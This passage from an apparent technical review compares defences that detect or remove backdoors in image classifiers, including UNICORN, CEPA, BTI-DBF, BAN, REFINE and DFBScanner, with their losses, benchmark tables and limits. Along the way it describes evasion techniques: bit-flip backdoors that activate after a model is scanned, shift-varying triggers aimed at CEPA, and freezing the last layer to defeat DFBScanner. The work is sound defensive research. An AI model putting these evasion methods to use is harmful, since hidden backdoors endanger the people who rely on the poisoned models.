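The SSIM limit might interfere with the search. The pattern adds a variance of 100 to each window, so in a flat patch of sky the term above is $58.5/158.5$, or about 0.37. The term exceeds 0.85 only where the standard deviation of the clean window is more than about 16 levels. A change people would barely notice can therefore fail UNICORN's test of visual similarity on a smooth picture.

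The SIG stripes should have the same problem, since a strength of 20 adds about twice the variance. Yet UNICORN's reconstructed SIG triggers still worked on most images, so the search evidently found a weaker or partial version that was enough. It would probably also find one for a checkerboard, unless a backdoor learned from 20 images responds only to something close to the exact pattern.

### Backdoors that the searched model does not have yet

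A trigger search also assumes that the model on the defender's disk is the same as the model that will run. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on the memory that holds the weights. In one, the attacker publishes a model that behaves like a clean one until a single flipped bit activates its backdoor. In another, a single altered bit implants a backdoor in a model while it is in use.

UNICORN searches the weights it is given, so we can infer that a search run before an attacker flips bits in them may find no planted trigger and correctly report a clean model. A defender could compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy while the model is in use, which takes less computation than any search.

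### Is an inexact trigger enough?

Wang and colleagues observe that a backdoor usually responds to triggers that resemble the planted one, so a defender who only wants to know whether a model is safe could accept a poor approximation of the trigger. On this view, most of the gaps above matter less than they seem, because the search can fail to reproduce an input-aware generator or a restyled photograph and still find a transformation that sends images to the target label.

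A search can detect some of these attacks without recovering the full trigger. One fixed patch is enough to expose a Dynamic Backdoor, and UNICORN flagged many input-aware models, although no one has shown that it recovered their trigger generators.

The search fails for source-specific and all-to-all triggers. In a balanced ten-class test, even the exact trigger sends only 20% of images to the target class if it is source-specific, and 10% to any one class if it is all-to-all, so there is no reason to expect an approximation to do better. If the search returns a trigger that works on 90% of images, it has found something other than the attacker's backdoor. It would then flag the model correctly only by luck, and it could flag a clean model in the same way.

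Many of UNICORN's scores in the *CatchBackdoor* tests lie between 50% and 80%, so a defender would have to lower the 90% threshold to catch those models. This works only if clean models lack triggers that score as high. But the best natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged more than 50% for every type except the warp, so a 50% threshold would flag most of these classifiers.

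## Is a learned input transformation needed at all?

Besides a verdict on the model, UNICORN gives the defender the trigger function $F$. Wang and colleagues list filtering out triggered inputs and repairing the model as uses for a recovered trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues tried both with the function that BTI-DBF recovers, using CIFAR-10 models:

- **Retraining.** The defender applies $F$ to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on both versions. This cut the ASR of a patch backdoor from 99.88% to 1.36%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.82% to 92.00%.
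- **Cleaning inputs.** The defender trains another network to undo $F$ and places it in front of the model. The patch's ASR fell to 1.23% and clean accuracy to 90.28%.
- **Filtering inputs.** The defender compares the model's labels for an input before and after cleaning, and rejects the input if they differ. Across six attacks, this caught 88.5% to 99.0% of triggered inputs. If half of the test inputs carried a trigger, the reported precision means that the filter also rejected 7% to 9% of clean inputs.

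The defender can also look at $F(x)$ to see what the attacker did, or feed $F(x)$ to a clean network to check whether the trigger is natural. These uses all depend on $F$ being close to the attacker's trigger. Some methods recover a simpler function than UNICORN does, and others recover none.

### CEPA: one shift in the features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, introduce a detector called CEPA. It gives each clean image $x$ its own change $\delta_x$, so it needs no formula for the trigger. The changes may look different in every picture, but they must all move the model's inner activations in roughly the same way. For a candidate label $c$, CEPA minimises the average over the clean images of

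$$-\log p_c(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\|h(x+\delta_x) - h(x) - \mu\|^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives label $c$, $h$ is the model up to some inner layer, and $\mu$ is the common shift. The search alternates between adjusting each $\delta_x$ by gradient descent and setting $\mu$ to the average shift. It starts from $\delta_x = 0$, raises $\lambda$ while more than 90% of the images get label $c$, and lowers it when fewer do.

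CEPA then compares the labels on two measures. For the target label, the size of the common shift, $\|\mu\|$, should be unusually large, and the ratio $\sigma/\|\mu\|$ should be unusually small, where $\sigma$ is the typical distance of the individual shifts from $\mu$.

In the invented three-neuron example, the trigger moved the features of the two images by $(0, -1, 3.7)$ and $(0, 0, 4.0)$. The average shift has size 3.9 and the ratio is about 0.13. For a label without a backdoor, the search might find the shifts $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, -2, 0)$. Their average has size 1.4 and the ratio is 1.

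Li and colleagues tested CEPA on four backdoored ResNet18 models and one clean one, all trained on CIFAR-10. The table lists the anomaly index for each backdoored model's target label and for the clean model's most suspicious label. As in Neural Cleanse, an index above 2 counts as a detection.

| Layer and measure | Patch | WaNet | Chessboard | Blend | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, size of shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
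| 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| 13, size of shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

CEPA exposes all four backdoors at layer 5, including a faint chessboard pattern that it misses at layer 13. Li and colleagues therefore suggest running CEPA on several layers and raising an alarm if any index reaches 2. That rule would flag their own clean model, which scored 2.02 at layer 13. The experiment used only one model per condition, so we can't estimate from it how often the rule would flag clean models.

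The layer also mattered in their test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For a patch in a VGG16 model, the two indices were 28.44 and 14.03 at layer 5 but about 0.5 at layer 10.

They also tried an attack designed to evade CEPA by making the trigger's shifts vary between images. The attacker had to poison half of the training set, and even then the backdoor worked on only 75% of images. CEPA detected it easily, but the attacker had disguised the shifts in the second-to-last layer, and CEPA looked at layer 5.

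CEPA doesn't learn a reusable function, so to put the trigger on a new image, the defender has to run another optimisation to find a change that moves that image's features by $\mu$. On new images, these changes had success rates of 91.11% for the patch, 88.89% for the blend, 81.11% for the warp and 93.33% for the chessboard. This is good evidence that $\mu$ leads to the target label, but weaker evidence that CEPA recovers the trigger, because the optimisation doesn't penalise large changes to the image. For the patch, the average change was in the right place but looked different from the original patch.

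### Do CEPA's criticisms of UNICORN hold up?

Li and colleagues argue that UNICORN needs two U-Nets for every candidate label, or two for every pair of classes if the trigger may work on only one source class. The count is right, but CEPA would also need a pairwise search in that case, with 90 runs for ten classes.

Their claim about computation is weaker. CEPA took about two hours for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using an RTX 3090 GPU, while UNICORN would take an estimated 20 minutes or so on similar hardware. For the CIFAR-100 model, CEPA took about 40 hours, even with only two clean images per class. Li and colleagues could train the CIFAR-10 classifier itself in 20 minutes.

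They also say, incorrectly, that the defender must already have suitable U-Nets or train them on clean data before searching for the trigger. They add that if the defender used the model's own training data for this, UNICORN would not really be a defence for someone who has only the finished model. UNICORN actually trains $P$ and $Q$ during the search, on ten clean images per class, the same number that CEPA uses.

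Li and colleagues' third criticism is that UNICORN limits the size of the mask, while CEPA has no such limit and can detect a chessboard that covers the whole image. But UNICORN's limit applies in the learned representation, where a change to the whole image may need only a few entries. Its success on photo filters shows that it can still find triggers that cover the image. Li and colleagues' criticism of the number of settings is stronger. UNICORN has four limits that the user must choose, and its results change a lot when they are wrong. CEPA adjusts $\lambda$ automatically and has fewer settings, although the choice of layer clearly matters.

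Finally, they suggest that UNICORN's reconstructed triggers have higher success rates partly because Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, compared with 1.8% in the CEPA experiments. A higher poisoning rate might make the backdoor easier to find, and a measurement by Xu, Liu and colleagues fits this. They hid a model's ordinary features and measured its loss on clean images using only the remaining features. The loss is high if those features belong to a backdoor. For a patch trigger, it was 0.17 with 1% of the training set poisoned, 0.35 with 5% and 2.06 with 10%.

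This can't explain the gap on WaNet, though. Li and colleagues poisoned 900 images from each of nine classes, 16.2% of the training set, to make the warp work. Yet CEPA's success rate was lowest on the warp, at 81.11%, while UNICORN's reconstructed warps reached 99.95% on the same architecture.

### BTI-DBF: start from the ordinary features

BTI-DBF keeps a learned input transformation but drops the loop over labels and the mask and pattern in the learned space. Xu, Huang and colleagues reason that because the defender has clean images, the defender can identify the features of those images more reliably than the features of an unknown trigger.

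The method first learns a mask $u$ over the feature layer. With $h$ and $g$ as the parts of the model before and after that layer, it minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\ g(u\odot h(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\ g((1-u)\odot h(x))\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The model should classify well using the features that $u$ selects, and badly using the rest. The method then trains one U-Net, $G$, to change an image so that the selected features stay the same and the others move as far as possible:

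$$\min_G\ \|u\odot(h(x)-h(G(x)))\| - \|(1-u)\odot(h(x)-h(G(x)))\|$$

A limit on the distance between $x$ and $G(x)$ keeps the change small. Neither step uses a target label. The defender identifies it afterwards as the label that the model gives most often to the images $G(x)$.

Xu, Huang and colleagues compared the features of reconstructed triggered images with those of real ones. They also recorded how often each method identified the target label, in 50 trials per attack. Each cell gives the feature distance, where lower is better, and then the share of trials with the right label:

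| Trigger (CIFAR-10) | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 22.52, 82% | 18.34, 100% | 7.81, 100% |
| Blend | 33.10, 92% | 2.19, 96% | 1.79, 100% |
| WaNet | 0.85, 18% | 0.50, 86% | 0.15, 100% |
| Input-aware | 0.13, 22% | 0.09, 18% | 0.03, 100% |
| BppAttack | 11.79, 16% | 12.38, 34% | 6.38, 98% |

BTI-DBF has the smallest distance in every row. Distances are only comparable within a row, and even there a small distance does not mean that a method reliably finds the right label. For the input-aware trigger, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN both had a distance of 0.09 but found the right label in only 18% of trials.

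UNICORN's 34% on BppAttack seems inconsistent with the 99.33% success rate its own paper reports for the same trigger and architecture. Both results could be right if UNICORN found working triggers for several labels, because then the most frequent label need not be the target. This would fit the re-test by Xu, Liu and colleagues, in which the default settings produced a working trigger in every model.

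On traffic signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, BTI-DBF identified the target label in at least 94% of trials for every attack. UNICORN did so in at most 42% of trials for the warp, input-aware and BppAttack triggers. These trials used only backdoored models, so they don't measure false alarms.

Working without a target label also helps with all-to-all backdoors, where a search for one label fails. Retraining on BTI-DBF's images cut the success rates of five all-to-all attacks from between 65% and 92% to 2.81% or less. But the method is sensitive to where it splits the model. It found the target label of every input-aware backdoor when it split the model at the last convolutional layer, but of only 16% when it split two layers earlier.

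### BAN: disturb the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues object that BTI-DBF's mask can fill with 1s. This follows from the first loss above, which is already low when the model classifies from all its features on one side of the mask and from none on the other. The mask for a patch backdoor summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, so it separated almost nothing. In their tests of BTI-DBF as a detector, it flagged 5 of 20 models with a patch, none of 20 with a blend and 7 of 20 with a warp. Adding a penalty on the size of $u$ raised these counts to 18, 20 and 18.

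A nearly full mask can be correct. Even with the penalty, the mask for WaNet summed to about 7,400, which left 10% of the layer for the backdoor, and the model classified clean images very badly from that 10%. The masks for the input-aware trigger and BppAttack left 4% and 13%. For these triggers, UNICORN's default of 10% of the feature layer seems about right.

Their own detector, BAN, perturbs the model's neurons instead of looking for a trigger. It multiplies the weights and bias of each neuron by a factor close to 1 (within 30% on CIFAR-10), choosing the factors that most increase the model's loss on clean images. The resulting mistakes spread over many labels in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them go to the target label, because the changed weights activate the attacker's shortcut. The effect varies between runs, so BAN also learns the mask $u$, with the size penalty,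 and classifies from the features outside it. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

On the CIFAR-10 models that Xu, Liu and colleagues used to re-test UNICORN, BAN flagged 290 of 300 backdoored models and none of the 60 clean ones. On two 200-class datasets, it flagged all 40 backdoored models and none of the 20 clean ones. BAN's developers ran these tests themselves, and the method looks sensitive to the weight of its mask penalty, which is set to 0.75. In one example, raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the sum of the mask from 7,898 to 597, taking it from nearly full to nearly empty.

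BAN can also repair a model without a trigger. The defender fine-tunes the model to give correct labels while its weights are disturbed. Across five attacks, the average ASR fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. Retraining the same models on BTI-DBF's reconstructed images left an average ASR of 24.47%, because it failed completely on the blend attack.

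### REFINE: rewrite every input

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, reached a similar conclusion about BTI-DBF by looking at the images it produced. BTI-DBF reconstructed a patch trigger well, and the cleaning network trained on that reconstruction removed the patch. For a blended trigger, the reconstruction looked very different from the original and the cleaning failed. Three of the researchers had also worked on BTI-DBF, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the criticism.

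REFINE protects a model without finding out whether it has a backdoor. The defender shuffles the labels so that none keeps its place, for example by making "cat" stand for "ship". A U-Net then learns to rewrite images so that the suspect model gives each one its shuffled label, and the defender reverses the shuffle to recover the original label. The suspect model's weights don't change. Training uses unlabelled clean images, with the suspect model's own predictions as labels, and an extra loss term encourages rewritten images of the same class to be similar.

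Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that a network that must preserve the model's original answers also has to preserve most of the image, including the trigger. Shuffling removes this restriction. The ASR was still 70.76% for a patch and 99.53% for a warp without shuffling, which reduced both to below 1%.

They compared REFINE with three methods that invert a trigger and then clean the inputs. These are averages over their seven attacks, calculated from the individual results:

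| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet subset accuracy | ImageNet subset ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.0% | 67.5% | 95.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 82.6% | 37.4% | 64.0% | 72.7% |
| UNICORN | 80.7% | 19.5% | 61.4% | 71.2% |
| BTI-DBF | 89.3% | 31.5% | 67.7% | 54.0% |
| REFINE | 90.5% | 1.1% | 66.5% | 1.5% |

This is the most direct test of whether UNICORN's function is good enough to clean inputs, and it did poorly. On the ImageNet subset it barely beat Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 it stopped more attacks than BTI-DBF but lost 11 points of clean accuracy.

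REFINE's reported results may overstate how well it works. Suppose a trigger survives the rewriting and the model still outputs the attacker's label, "cat". Reversing the shuffle turns "cat" into some other label, so the attack counts as a failure even though the image still gets a wrong label. The main results give the ASR but not the accuracy on triggered images, so readers can't tell how often REFINE repaired the input and how often it only changed one wrong label to another. The difference matters because misreading a stop sign can be dangerous even if it isn't read as the speed limit sign the attacker wanted.

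REFINE requires every input to pass through an extra network for as long as the model is in use, and it does not alert the defender to a backdoor. It is also a learned input transformation, though it destroys triggers without having to imitate them.

### DFBScanner: read the last layer

DFBScanner needs no images. A classifier's last layer computes each label's score by multiplying the features by that label's weights and adding a bias. Yu and colleagues reason that the target label must score highest on triggered images of every class, so training tends to give that label unusual weights or an unusual bias.

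The target label stands out in different ways in different models. In some backdoored networks, its weights were larger on average. In a ResNet18 with a blended trigger, its weights looked ordinary but its bias was the largest of any label. DFBScanner therefore calculates up to 62 measures for each label, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias, and combines a selection of them into one score per label. If the list of scores differs too much from the average list for clean models, it flags the model and names the label with the highest score.

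In a test with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoors and had a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. The false-alarm rate was 4.19% on the full set of 382 clean models and 7.14% on the CIFAR-10 models. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 also varied with the architecture, from 100% for ResNet18 to 80% for VGG16 and 66% for a small network with six convolutional layers.

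The method flagged all 120 models with all-to-all backdoors and all 40 models in which an attacker had implanted a backdoor by flipping bits in the stored weights. UNICORN's design handles both kinds of backdoor badly. Because a scan takes about a millisecond, a defender could repeat it while the model is running.

DFBScanner is also easy to evade. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its last layer and then plant the backdoor in the earlier layers. This reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and attack success rate by eight to nine points, which many attackers would accept. DFBScanner does not reconstruct the trigger, and Yu and colleagues leave repair to future work.

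### When is the function worth its cost?

A reconstructed function is hard to justify for someone who has to accept or reject a model. BAN is faster than UNICORN and raised no false alarms in its developers' tests, whereas UNICORN flagged a third of the same clean models. A platform with thousands of models could run DFBScanner first, as long as it doesn't treat a pass as proof that a model is clean, because an attacker can defeat the scanner by freezing one layer.

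Repairing a classifier doesn't require a learned transformation either. BAN's fine-tuning removed backdoors that remained after retraining on reconstructed triggers. Chen, Shao and colleagues point out that training a network to undo a falsely reconstructed trigger may damage ordinary features while leaving the real trigger effective.

A learned input transformation is worth having when the defender needs to know what the trigger is. An investigator may want to search stored camera images for ones that an attacker has altered, or to find out whether a supplier planted the backdoor or it came from the training data. A list of suspicious neurons or a large bias isn't enough for either task, but a trigger that the investigator can look at and try on other networks might be.

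Even then, BTI-DBF may be a better first choice than UNICORN. It also produces triggered images, in about a minute on CIFAR-10, and its features were closer to the real ones in the table above. UNICORN's extra computation produces a mask and a pattern in a learned space, which help only if a person can interpret that space, and Wang and colleagues have not shown that a person can. UNICORN is probably most useful for a blend or another trigger that BTI-DBF reconstructs badly, run on one label that a faster method has already flagged.
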